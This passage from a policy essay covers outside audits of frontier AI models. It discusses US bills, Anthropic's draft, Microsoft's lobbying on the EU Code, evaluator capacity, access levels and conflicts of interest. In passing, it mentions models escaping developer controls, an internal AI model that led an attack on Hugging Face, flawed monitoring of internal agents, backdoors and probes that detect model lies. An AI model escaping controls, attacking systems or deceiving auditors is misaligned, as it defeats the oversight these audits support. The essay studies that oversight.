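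The bill also wouldn't require assessments right away. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and very large developers would then have a year from the day the first verifier with spare capacity gets a licence. If Congress passed the bill on 1 January 2027 and the rules took the full 180 days, no developer would need a verifier until the middle of 2028.

### Stopping a dangerous model

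A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use, with or without a referral.

The first order is provisional and takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. The Secretary normally has to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but can skip this if the danger is too imminent. The order lasts up to 45 days, during which the developer can get a hearing before the Commerce Department. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it. No court can review the provisional order until there is a final one, except on constitutional grounds. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and wilfully breaking one could mean up to ten years in prison.

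The bill would also make its emergency procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An administration could no longer use informal pressure to delay a release on those grounds, as the government reportedly did with models from Anthropic and OpenAI in the summer of 2026.

A model can fail the assessment and still fall far short of the threshold at which the Secretary can stop it. A verifier might conclude that a model's risks outweigh its benefits, although no catastrophe is imminent. The developer would have to explain what it intended to do, and then send the government the verifier's opinion of whether this was enough. But the bill has no separate penalty for keeping such a model on sale.

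OpenAI supports the bill, although its own proposals, as Fathom described them, would give the government an advisory role. A federal law would free OpenAI from several state laws and give it a right to challenge orders that it now has no clear way to contest. OpenAI would also have to pay for a verifier that reports to the government, so these benefits don't make its support insincere.

### Anthropic's draft

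On 16 October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically evaluate a developer and its frontier models, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The developer could pay the evaluators, as long as payment didn't depend on the result. The evaluators would have 72 hours after completing an assessment to report an imminent danger.

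On paper, this is closer to a requirement for outside testing than anything in Illinois, because evaluators must assess the models as well as the company. But Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, points out that evaluators could certify themselves and that the Commerce Department might never set standards for them or for what makes a model safe. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available". That seems likely, since the company that chooses the evaluator also bears the burden of a thorough evaluation.

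The draft would also require the government to go to court to stop a model. Commerce would have to show a foreseeable, imminent risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's controls would cause more than $1 billion in damage or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The judge would decide without deferring to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the draft would not also require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model in use.

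Hashim does consider the draft's provisions on company security, models that escape containment and automated AI research better than the FRONTIER Act's. METR's work at Anthropic and OpenAI has shown that the last two dangers are more than theoretical.

Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied a few days after the leak. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his reply at length. Cimino said the draft put ideas that Anthropic had promoted for months into legislative language, and didn't include everything the company wanted. He thought the power to halt a model was substantial and open to abuse, so a court should apply a meaningful standard, but not one so high that the government could never use the power. He agreed that it was probably time to reconsider the damage thresholds, which came from California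 law.

The concern about abuse is reasonable. Anthropic has good reason to want a judge involved, since it has been in a long legal dispute with the Pentagon and the government restricted its models that summer. Cimino compared the procedure to how courts handle urgent workplace or chemical dangers. But Mowshowitz notes that American workplace safety law lets a judge issue a temporary order without first notifying the employer, and argues that the government should be able to take down a dangerous model before arguing about it.

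If the government wrongly suspends a model for 45 days, the developer loses money and its customers lose a service, but waiting too long could allow damage that may be impossible to undo. That favours the FRONTIER Act's approach of issuing quick, short-lived orders, though the case for it would be stronger if a judge could review an order within days.

### Should federal law override state law?

Both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would preempt, or override, much of what the states have done. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that put "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, third-party auditing and verification, and incident reporting. The word "new" leaves some room to argue that existing state laws would survive, but Hashim reads both texts as overriding SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315.

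States could still enforce general laws, protect children, regulate businesses that use AI and set conditions for the AI that their agencies buy. Their attorneys general could request the federal reports and could sue developers that break the federal rules.

The bill's supporters want to avoid 50 sets of rules. Scott Peters, a co-sponsor, praised its "clear, uniform" standards in a statement from Rep. Obernolte's office. A catastrophe wouldn't be confined to one state, and the federal government has access to classified information about weapons, which Illinois lacks. A single federal verifier would also cost a developer less than separate audits for several states.

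The states have so far copied one another. Davis Wright Tremaine calls the California, New York and Illinois laws "substantially harmonized" and considers them a national standard in practice. A patchwork of state rules is therefore mostly a future concern, though it could become real if states start to require different tests of the same model.

Opponents of an override point out that the states acted because Congress didn't. When Pritzker signed SB 315, he said Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but had been unwilling to, the Daily Herald reported. Anthropic (2025) made a milder version of this argument when it endorsed SB 53, saying it preferred federal rules but that "powerful AI advancements won’t wait for consensus in Washington".

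In June 2026, the federal bill's sponsors released an earlier version as a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, as Mollenkamp reported for CQ-Roll Call. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The July bill limits the override to three subjects but sets no end date for it.

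The trade looks fairly good in the case of the very largest developers. A similar federal audit would replace their annual compliance audit in Illinois, and a verifier would also judge whether their safeguards are adequate. The trade looks worse for smaller developers and over time. The Under Secretary could raise the bill's thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but not lower them. If a company learned to build an equally dangerous model with less computing power, the federal rules wouldn't cover it, and only Congress, not the regulator or the states, could change that.

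The override would also cover state proposals that would require more than Illinois does. Independent tests under a Massachusetts Senate provision and assessments under California's proposed Assure Act would fall within the second of the three areas if they concerned catastrophic risk. States would lose the chance to find out whether mandatory testing works before Congress decides on it for the whole country.

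Anthropic's draft goes further and would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thinks this would probably make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now. Cimino replied that Anthropic supports overriding state laws only in exchange for a very strong federal standard, and promised to rewrite language that was "not precise enough". The new text would make clearer that states can still set standards for independent evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down its models. Nat Purser of AVERI, the institute Miles Brundage founded, said that if Congress overrides state safety laws, it should at least create federal rules that can evolve.

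The Illinois Act contains a less drastic way to avoid duplication. The state can designate a federal law as a substitute if its requirements, including those on independent audits, are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer that complies with the federal law then counts as complying with the Illinois Act. If other states did the same, developers could follow one set of rules for as long as the federal rules were as strict as the states', and Congress wouldn't have to forbid state rules.

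## Is outside review needed when a developer has its own experts?

None of the American laws and bills exempts a large developer from outside review on the grounds that its own staff are good at testing models. In Europe, Microsoft asked for a similar exemption while experts were drafting the Code of Practice. The request is understandable, because the leading developers employ many of the people who know most about evaluating AI. They may reasonably wonder what they would learn from a less experienced outside evaluator with two weeks to examine a model.

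### Microsoft's three conditions

On 8 April 2025 Microsoft's German subsidiary sent Germany's economics ministry a five-page paper, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* (GPAI means general-purpose AI). The German parliament's public lobbying register, Lobbyregister, lists Microsoft Deutschland GmbH as the sender in its entry *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025).

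The third draft would have made outside assessment before release the default. Microsoft wanted the Code merely to encourage it, and only when all of these conditions held:

- the model poses additional risks compared with existing models with systemic risk
- the developer lacks the expertise to assess those risks itself
- the developer can find qualified outside assessors

Microsoft pointed to Recital 114, which allows internal testing, and also gave practical reasons against requiring outside evaluation. It said that few outsiders are expert in assessing a model's systemic risks, that the science of evaluation is young, and that nobody yet has well-founded criteria for judging whether an outside test is valid. It argued that a mandate would therefore use up limited resources for managing risk without a clear benefit. Microsoft did see some role for outsiders, such as contributing to a company's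 internal tests or reporting flaws through bug bounties, which pay people for finding them.

The expertise condition would send scarce assessors to the developers that most need them, which is a better argument for it than the ones Microsoft made. Suppose only three teams in the world can competently test whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. If one of them spends a month at a company with twenty biologists, it can't spend that month at a company with none.

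### From "or" to "and"

Microsoft took its conditions from an earlier version of the Code. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from December 2024, called for an outside assessment of a particular risk if the developer couldn't show that its model posed no more risk than models already on the EU market, or if it lacked the expertise or information to assess the risk itself. A developer that searched in good faith and found no qualified assessor could rely on its own assessment and explain why.

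The drafters meant this as a compromise. Developers had complained that outside assessment might be unnecessary and onerous, and feared it would turn into official approval before release, while other groups wanted compulsory testing. Microsoft used nearly the same conditions, but joined them with "and" where the drafters had written "or". The table shows what each version calls for when a qualified assessor is available. For the final Code, "adds no risk" means the model is similarly safe or safer.

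| The new model | The developer's expertise | Second draft | Microsoft's proposal | Final Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May add risk | Sufficient | Outside assessment | Nothing | Outside tests |
| May add risk | Insufficient | Outside assessment | Encouragement only | Outside tests |
| Adds no risk | Sufficient | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Adds no risk | Insufficient | Outside assessment | Nothing | Nothing |

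The most important row is the first, which describes a well-staffed company about to release the most capable model yet. The second draft would have required outside review of that company's model, while Microsoft wouldn't even have encouraged the company to seek it.

The drafters had already dropped the expertise condition by March 2025. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI's effects on society, welcomed changes that made it harder for developers to "self-exclude" from outside assessment. Samwald and colleagues didn't restore the condition for model evaluations in the final Code, and Microsoft signed it anyway.

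### Why the Code treats security differently

The drafters removed the expertise condition from model evaluations but added it to security reviews. Appendix 4.5 of the final Code covers how a developer ensures that nobody can steal a model's unreleased weights. Its first point calls for independent outside security reviews only "if internal expertise is inadequate". The second draft had no such condition and called for every signatory to have frequent reviews by an accredited third party.

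The final Code gives no reason for the difference. A shortage of assessors can't explain it, because security auditing is an established trade with published standards, and companies regularly buy such audits. Microsoft's complaints about scarce experts and immature methods apply much better to model evaluation. If the drafters had followed Microsoft's reasoning, they would have kept the exception for model evaluation instead of removing it.

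The developer's own interests may explain more. If thieves copy a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, the developer loses something valuable, so it has a commercial reason to find weaknesses in its security. It has no such reason to discover that its model can help with a weapon. Even its commercial interest in security is limited, because a thief might use the stolen model to attack other people, and the developer wouldn't bear most of that harm.

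A security team also has a clearer target. Samwald and colleagues describe the outside attackers they have in mind as roughly equal to ten experienced professionals spending several months and up to €1 million on an operation. A competent team can test the defenses by trying to break in with those resources. Nobody has a comparable standard for how persuasive a model can be before it threatens an election.

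The exception is also narrower than it looks, because the same appendix calls for frequent red-teaming and competitive bug bounties however expert the developer is. Bounties bring in outsiders, but only to test public-facing systems, not the controls inside the company. The Code lists AI models among the possible insider threats, and METR found flaws in how both Anthropic and OpenAI monitored their internal agents, though neither company would have described its expertise as inadequate. The security exception therefore looks like a mistake, at least for controls on a company's own AI agents.

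### Competence and credibility

A developer's expertise determines whether it can find a danger, but not whether the developer will tell anyone else about it, or whether others should believe the developer when it reports none.

Suppose a model has 100 hazards. The developer's evaluators detect 80 of them, and the company reports 75% of those to the authorities, who therefore learn of 60. If better evaluators detected all 100 and the company still reported 75%, the authorities would learn of 75, and more expertise could not raise that number.

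Suppose instead that an outsider also reviews the model. The outsider detects only 70 of the 100 hazards, fewer than the developer's original team, but reports every one it detects. If the two detect hazards independently, the outsider finds 70% of the 40 hazards that would otherwise have stayed unknown, which adds 28 and brings the total to 88. Half of those 28 are hazards the developer had missed, and half are hazards it had found but not reported.

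If the developer detects a share *d* of the hazards and reports a share *r* of those it detects, and an independent outsider detects and reports a share *o* of the hazards, the share that becomes known is 1 − (1 − *dr*)(1 − *o*).

The gain is smaller if the developer and the outsider use the same methods and so overlook the same hazards. In the extreme case, all 70 of the hazards the outsider finds are among the 80 that the developer detected. The outsider then finds, on average, 17.5 of the 20 that the developer did not report, which brings the total to 77.5. That is still slightly more than the developer would report with perfect evaluators and no outsider.

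Microsoft's argument is stronger under other assumptions. If the developer reports everything it detects, 80 hazards become known without outside help, and an outsider with exactly the same blind spots adds nothing, so the money would be better spent on the developer's own team. Outside review is also worth much less if the company can block half of the independent outsider's findings, which lowers the total from 88 to 74.

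The example ignores false alarms, which outsiders can also raise. It treats all hazards as equally serious and assumes that a company conceals a random quarter of those it finds. Real companies have the most to gain from concealing the hazards that would be most expensive to fix, and some of those may be the most serious.

Nobody knows any company's real reporting rate. METR's reviews of Anthropic found faults in how the company presented its evidence, but no danger that it had hidden, so an assumed rate of 75% may be too low for Anthropic. But the public can't observe the rate, and hiring more experts doesn't help an honest company prove that it reports everything.

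A law could improve candour at little cost, without outside testers, by punishing false statements and protecting employees who speak up, as Illinois does. In the example, raising the reporting rate from 75% to 95% would bring the total to 76, about what perfect expertise would achieve. But it wouldn't uncover hazards the developer had missed, and a rule against false statements deters a company only if somebody might notice one.

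### Who decides that a developer has enough expertise?

Microsoft didn't specify who would judge whether a developer's expertise was sufficient. In practice the developer would probably decide, and a company that badly lacked expertise might not notice.

In the same paper, Microsoft asked the drafters to delete the qualifications that the third draft set for a developer's own evaluation teams, such as a PhD. This was a fair request in one respect, because no standard shows that people with doctorates test models better. In a large company, researchers may design an evaluation that security engineers then run. But Microsoft also wanted a rule that depends on expertise, which is hard to reconcile with removing the criteria for recognising it. The final Code keeps the qualifications as indications of expertise and accepts equivalent experience, which seems a sensible answer to the complaint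 about PhDs.

Under the second draft, a developer would have explained in its report to the AI Office whether it had enough expertise. Officials could have disputed the explanation, but the report was due only when the model went on the market, too late for a test before release.

A developer's expertise also varies by risk. A company with good security researchers may employ no virologists, so a general judgement that it is competent wouldn't be much use. For some weapons, testers need classified knowledge, which a company could lack even if it hired outstanding nuclear physicists. The second draft covered this by asking whether a developer lacked "expertise or information", and gave sensitive national security information as its example, but Microsoft's condition mentions only expertise.

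A regulator could measure expertise more directly. In the United States, many medical laboratories have to analyse samples that an outside body sends them without revealing the right answer. An AI regulator could give developers models with known hidden dangers and count how many their teams find. This would be much better evidence of expertise than a list of degrees. However, it would test only whether teams can find dangers, not whether they would normally report them, because a company that knows the regulator is marking its answers has a strong incentive to report what it finds.

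### Would the largest companies escape?

Exempting developers that have their own experts would favour companies that can afford them. Soder and Oueslati point out that testing a general-purpose model requires expertise ranging from cybersecurity to social science. Large developers can hire all the specialists they need, while small ones depend much more on outside help. If outside assessment were compulsory only for developers without enough expertise, small companies would have to pay for it, while the makers of the most capable models would generally be exempt.

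Microsoft's own proposal wouldn't have had this effect, because it only encouraged outside assessment and required no spending. The number of small companies at risk is also limited, because the drafters expected only a few developers to make models with systemic risk, and a company that can pay to train one can usually pay to have it tested. The final Code also lets small and medium-sized signatories ask the AI Office for support with outside evaluations.

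I would be more worried about the effect on hiring, if the law were to reward companies for having experts.

A developer could qualify for an exemption by hiring staff from independent evaluators, which would leave fewer qualified assessors for everyone else. Under Microsoft's conditions, this hiring would strengthen the developer's case in two ways, because it would have more expertise of its own and more difficulty finding outside experts. But an exemption would also give companies a reason to build strong safety teams, which would be useful even if nobody checked their work.

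### What insiders know

Insiders usually know the model better than outside reviewers. They have worked with earlier versions, they know what went into the training data, and they can test for months, while METR had ten business days with Claude Mythos 5.1. Company staff also saw sooner than METR's team that AI was speeding up research.

But the Code calls for outside tests in addition to the developer's own, so outside testers don't have to be better than the developer's experts. They only have to find something those experts missed, or confirm something the public would otherwise have to take on trust. In the invented example, the outside tester was the weaker one and still found 28 hazards that the developer had missed.

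Insiders also have an advantage partly because they have more information, but a developer can remedy that by sharing it with outsiders, as Anthropic and OpenAI did when METR tested their monitoring. Microsoft, however, asked the drafters to put less emphasis on giving evaluators access to a model's internals, specific data and computing power. Outsiders with little access will tend to produce shallow results, which make outside testing look pointless.

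### Where companies already check themselves

The best precedent for Microsoft's position is in the AI Act. Under Article 43, developers check their own compliance for most of the systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets credit. They review their quality management and technical documentation, then sign a declaration that the system meets the rules. If a start-up that sells hiring software is trusted to do this, it seems odd not to trust Microsoft.

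But the Act lets the start-up assess itself regardless of its expertise. According to the recitals, lawmakers limited outside assessment, at least at first, partly because professional certifiers had little experience with such systems. This supports Microsoft's point about scarce assessors, but not the idea that a developer's own experts make outside assessors unnecessary.

Developers of biometric systems, such as facial recognition, can generally choose to assess their own systems if they have fully applied harmonised standards. Otherwise, they need an outside body. An inspector can later compare the system with the standard. No harmonised standard exists yet for models with systemic risk, so an inspector would have much less to compare a developer's own assessment with. Immature testing methods, which Microsoft gave as a reason against outside tests, also make internal tests harder to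 rely on.

European product law mostly sorts products by how dangerous they are, and outside assessors become involved as the hazard rises. The maker of a simple non-sterile syringe can certify it alone, and manufacturers check the least hazardous pressure equipment themselves. Soder and Oueslati therefore oversimplify a little when they ask how general-purpose AI can escape outside assessment when syringes and boilers can't. Even for some dangerous pressure equipment, the law lets competent manufacturers do much of the testing, provided an outside body has approved their quality system and keeps inspecting it.

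The EU's 2023 Machinery Regulation, due to apply from January 2027, will let makers of most machines certify their own products but require an outside body to certify safety components that use machine learning to change their own behaviour, however good the maker's engineers are.

American carmakers certify that their own cars meet federal safety standards, but the standards are precise, and the regulator buys cars, tests them and can order a recall. Volkswagen's diesel cars show what can go wrong when regulators rely on a manufacturer's results. For years the company used its expertise to cheat, selling cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and ran the pollution controls properly only during the test. Researchers at West Virginia University helped to expose this by measuring emissions on ordinary roads.

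Large banks can use their own models to calculate how much capital they need, once a supervisor has approved the models. The results varied more from bank to bank than supervisors thought differences in risk could justify. In 2017 the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, agreed that the total from a bank's own models can't fall below 72.5% of the total from the standard formulas. AI regulators have no standard formula they could use to set a similar limit.

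Aviation comes closest to an exemption for qualified experts. After the 737 MAX crashes, Congress let manufacturers' employees keep certifying aircraft for the regulator, but required the regulator to approve each of them individually and barred their managers from interfering with their work. An AI law could do the same for a developer's evaluators. The regulator would then decide who was expert enough, and the evaluators would have some protection if they reported unfavorable results. But the regulator would need staff who understood the tests well enough to notice an approved evaluator's mistakes.

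## Are there enough qualified and independent evaluators for a mandate?

A law requiring developers to hire outside evaluators doesn't ensure that enough competent ones will be available when it takes effect. Microsoft's complaint that few outsiders can assess these models therefore matters even to people who reject the exemption Microsoft requested. The public also needs a reason to trust the evaluators, and providing one may be harder than training more evaluators.

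### How many people can do the work

Around the start of 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety assessments of frontier AI. METR had between 21 and 50 staff, and Apollo Research, which specialises in testing models for deception, had 15 to 20. The UK's AI Security Institute was much larger, with more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. The six people METR sent to Anthropic in October would have been 12% to 29% of its staff at the start of the year.

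The supply of capable evaluators was already lagging behind the technology in 2024, according to *Ecosystem Requirements* from NTIA, a US agency that advises the president on telecommunications. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, calls the field "relatively nascent".

Whether a few hundred people are enough depends on what the law requires. Suppose ten new models a year each need outside tests for the four risks in the EU's Code of Practice, and each test takes four people four weeks. That is 640 person-weeks, or a year's work for about 14 people. Designing good tests takes longer than running them, but even if it took five times as long, the programme would need a little over 80 people. These inputs are invented, and real tests vary a great deal, but the present workforce could probably manage a mandate limited to testing the most capable models before release.

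Brundage and colleagues think evaluators could provide broad coverage at a modest depth, but couldn't examine every frontier developer as thoroughly as the riskiest models may eventually deserve. There are also shortages of particular skills that aren't visible in the total number of evaluators, since an expert on deception can't judge whether a model gives useful advice on growing a virus. Developers sometimes hire these evaluators to add to their own capacity when testing is most intense (Frontier Model Forum, 2025).

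Brundage and colleagues suggest recruiting more evaluators from universities, where many researchers already have the technical skills and could use the income. They would also let law firms, accountants and security testers work as subcontractors under a lead auditor who takes overall responsibility. In *Schellman CEO* (2026), Avani Desai, who runs the assurance firm Schellman, similarly argues that technical evaluators understand how models behave and assurance professionals understand controls and evidence, but neither group is automatically qualified to assess everything. Schellman sells this kind of work, but Desai's point seems right. An accountant could check whether a company followed its release procedure without being able to judge whether its biology tests were any good.

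Fear of lawsuits may further shrink the supply of evaluators. If a small non-profit reports a serious danger, the developer could sue it for far more than its budget, so it might sensibly turn down the riskiest models. Brundage and colleagues want legal protection for evaluators who follow good practice, with limits so that someone is still liable if there is a catastrophe.

The EU has an additional problem, because all eight founding members of the AI Evaluator Forum are in the United States or the UK. A European think tank, interface, wants the AI Office and national governments to build a market for evaluators with grants and competitions, and to consider expanding their own public testing institutes.

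### How much access an evaluator needs

Evaluators with poor access waste some of their scarce time, so how many evaluators a mandate needs depends partly on what developers let them see. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed three access levels to define "appropriate" access in the EU's Code. Each level combines access to the model with information about it.

| Level | Access to the model | Examples of information | When it might suit | Matching phrase in the Code |
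|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: send requests and read the answers, sometimes with the model's reasoning or from a helpful-only version | A list of safeguards; topics left out of the training data | A minor update, or a model with low systemic risk | "Best practice" |
| AL2 | Grey-box: also see some internal activity and train the model further on the evaluator's own data | How the developer ran its tests; how well its safety filters work | A significant jump in ability | "The state of the art" |
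| AL3 | White-box: see and change the model's internal states in full | Complete internal test reports; a detailed breakdown of the training data | A step change in ability, or a release decision that depends on the results | "More innovative" processes |

The last column is the researchers' interpretation of the Code, which the AI Office doesn't have to accept. If the Office did accept it, a developer could often argue that black-box access was enough, because the Code treats "best practice" as one kind of appropriate access.

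Evaluators also need enough time. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with the 20 business days in the Code. They think evaluators with three weeks or less can usually find only the obvious problems, because they have to rely on existing tests and can't rerun the ones that fail. Better access can partly make up for a lack of time. For example, an evaluator who can see the probabilities a model assigned to its possible next words needs fewer attempts to get a reliable average. But Charnock and colleagues doubt that one kind of access can generally replace another. A backdoor, which is a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour, may be almost impossible to find by asking the model questions.

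Salil Goyal, Sarah Cen and Daniel Ho measured such trade-offs in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* They trained small neural networks, called probes, to carry out three kinds of audit. They varied how much of the audited model a probe could access, how many queries it could work from, and the probe's size, a proxy for the auditor's computing power. They ran each combination 64 times.

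The first audit used 1,650 small models, built for the purpose, to estimate how differently a model treats two groups of people on average. For all but the smallest probes, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, on a scale where the largest possible gap is 1. Seeing inside the model reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. That makes sense, because an auditor can measure unequal treatment from a model's answers if there are enough of them.

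In the second audit, a dishonest developer sometimes replied to a query with the model's answer to a different query. Each probe's score was how often it rated a faked answer as more suspicious than an honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Probes given only the final answers scored about 0.5, regardless of the probe's size or the number of queries. Access to the model's internal workings raised the score by about 0.19 on average.

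The third audit tested how well probes detected lies told by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The probes scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no access to the model's internals. They scored 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and access to one layer (one stage of the model's computation), and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and access to one layer. Access to more layers added almost nothing.

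These lie detectors did worse on kinds of lie they hadn't been trained on. The average score of probes with the most data and full access fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and on one kind of lie some did no better than guessing. More access sometimes made the results worse, perhaps because the probes had learned details specific to their training examples.

So how far other resources can make up for limited access depends on the audit. A developer worried about its secrets could reasonably offer a fairness auditor more queries instead of a view inside the model. But if the developer might be faking the model's answers, as Volkswagen faked its emissions results, more queries won't help an auditor who sees only the answers. None of the three audits measured a dangerous ability, and most of the audited models were tiny. The results are therefore a good reason for a law to match access to the purpose of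 each test, but they don't show how much access a bioweapons test needs.

### Keeping secrets safe

Developers have legitimate reasons to be careful about the access they give evaluators. Someone who can see a model's word probabilities may be able to work out details of its design. A malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only version to plan a cyberattack, and leaked notes on how to get past a safety filter would help criminals.

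Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks. An API can let evaluators examine some of a model's internal activity while the weights stay on the developer's servers. To protect documents, companies can use accounts that expire, logs of who opened what, and on-site reading rooms. Businesses already use similar arrangements in mergers, where a "clean team" studies confidential material but takes no part in decisions that could exploit it.

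A more ambitious remedy is the secure enclave, a sealed environment on a computer chip where an evaluator can test a model without seeing its weights or revealing the tests to the developer. OpenMined, which builds software for this, has tried it with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, but according to Brundage and colleagues, only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

These remedies have drawbacks, and they may leave fewer people able to evaluate models. If evaluators use a laptop that the developer monitors, the developer can learn what they are testing for, so the EU's rules let the Commission have logging switched off. Strict security also favours large evaluators, since a university group may not be able to afford vetted staff and locked rooms. American export controls could prevent some foreign experts from seeing certain information.

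### What each level of audit can show

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that describe how much confidence to place in an evaluation's result. These are separate from access levels, which describe what an evaluator can see.

| Level | What the auditor does | What it can find | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Tests one system for a few weeks to a few months, through an API and with some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take great skill to bring out; undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
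| AAL-2, moderate | Spends months on one or more systems, interviews staff, and checks records and samples of the company's own tests | Negligence; cherry-picked results; policies that staff ignore | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Monitors the whole company for years and can examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
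| AAL-4, very high | Verifies continuously, with tamper-evident records and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues admit that the cost estimates are loose guesses, but money doesn't look like the main obstacle for the largest developers. Ten AAL-2 audits a year might cost around $10 million, while Anthropic and Accenture together expect to invest about $400 million a year in their embedded evaluation work. For a small company, however, a cost of $300,000 could prevent a model's release.

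Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They designed AAL-4 partly for treaties, such as one between the United States and China, that neither side would trust the other to keep. They thought AAL-2 would be feasible by mid-2026, but METR's autumn study of Anthropic suggests that it is still difficult. The study was roughly long enough for AAL-2 and included enough interviews, but it lacked the required tests of the company's systems and records of how the company divides its computing power.

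An accurate audit of one model can also give a false picture of the company's overall risk. An auditor might find that the company's main product is well protected but never learn of a riskier internal model, such as the one that led the attack on Hugging Face.

Existing rules don't fit this scale neatly. The outside tests in the EU's Code resemble AAL-1. An Illinois auditor reviews a company's internal controls, as in AAL-2, but doesn't have to run the model tests required for AAL-1.

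### Who picks, pays and dismisses the evaluator

METR takes no money from developers for its assessments, but Anthropic still chose METR and could end its access. Refusing a fee therefore removes only one of the ways a developer can influence an evaluator. The main alternatives differ in who pays the evaluator, who chooses it and who controls its access.

| Arrangement | Who selects | Who pays | Who can dismiss | Main weakness |
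|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer hires, as in Illinois | Developer | Developer | Developer, by hiring someone else next year | The evaluator has a reason to please its client |
| Licensing, as in the FRONTIER Act | Developer, from a list of licensed firms | Developer | The regulator can revoke a licence | The developer can look for the most lenient firm on the list |
| Levy | Depends on the rules of the fund | All developers, into a common fund | The body that runs the fund | The industry may come to control that body |
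| Assignment | Regulator | Developer or a common fund | Regulator | The regulator must know who is good at what |
| Government testing | Government | Taxpayers | Government | Political pressure, and difficulty competing for staff |

The best evidence on how to choose, pay and check evaluators comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to choose and pay their own auditors. Esther Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment in which some factories instead got a randomly assigned auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that someone might repeat the measurements. Under the old system, auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and their factories polluted less.

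The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from assignment alone. Checking the auditors was also easier than it would be in AI, because a second inspector could measure the same chimney. But the experiment is strong evidence that auditors can behave very differently when the client no longer chooses and pays them.

A levy wouldn't have to be large. If each of ten developers paid $2 million a year, the fund could pay for a $1 million audit of each and have $10 million left to train evaluators and develop tests. Combining a levy with assigning evaluators to developers would come closest to the arrangement in Gujarat. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* proposes a single body to accredit and fund evaluators, because developers now select their own. But a mistake or a political appointment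 at the clearinghouse would affect every evaluator.

Insurers could also pay for evaluations. They lose money if they underestimate a risk, so they have a stronger reason than the developer to want an accurate report. This would work best for ordinary losses, such as an AI agent deleting a customer's files. No insurer could cover the worst catastrophes, so none would have enough at stake to pay for a thorough search for those risks.

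Brundage and colleagues don't recommend a particular payment model, but they wanted progress by the end of 2026 in making evaluators less directly dependent on developers for funding. Staff of METR, Apollo Research and other evaluators helped write the paper, so if it recommended a model, some of its writers would be recommending how to fund their own employers.

### Rules about conflicts of interest

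Evaluators have started to write rules for themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) says that frontier AI companies shouldn't own or govern an embedded evaluator, do other significant business with it, or reward it for particular findings. On a plain reading, Anthropic breaks the rule against other significant business by choosing an evaluator owned by Accenture, its partner in a joint investment.

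The forum also has a longer standard for evaluations, AEF-1, which requires evaluators to disclose conflicts such as financial dependence on a developer. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the standard has many loopholes. According to Bak-Coleman, its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and the standard lets donors to an evaluator hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Bak-Coleman also argues that it can't prevent an evaluator from softening a report in the hope of being invited to assess the next model.

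The gaps about jobs and donors would be fairly easy to fill. METR's November study already went further by disclosing that a team member had turned down an offer from Anthropic. The hope of future access is harder to deal with because disclosure doesn't remove it. Only a right to future access would, and that can come from a law or a regulator but not from the evaluator's own code of conduct. An evaluator that can do without access is in a stronger position. In the discussion under Buck Shlegeris's notes on third-party assessment, someone from Redwood Research wrote that losing official relationships with developers would be disappointing but wouldn't threaten Redwood's existence.

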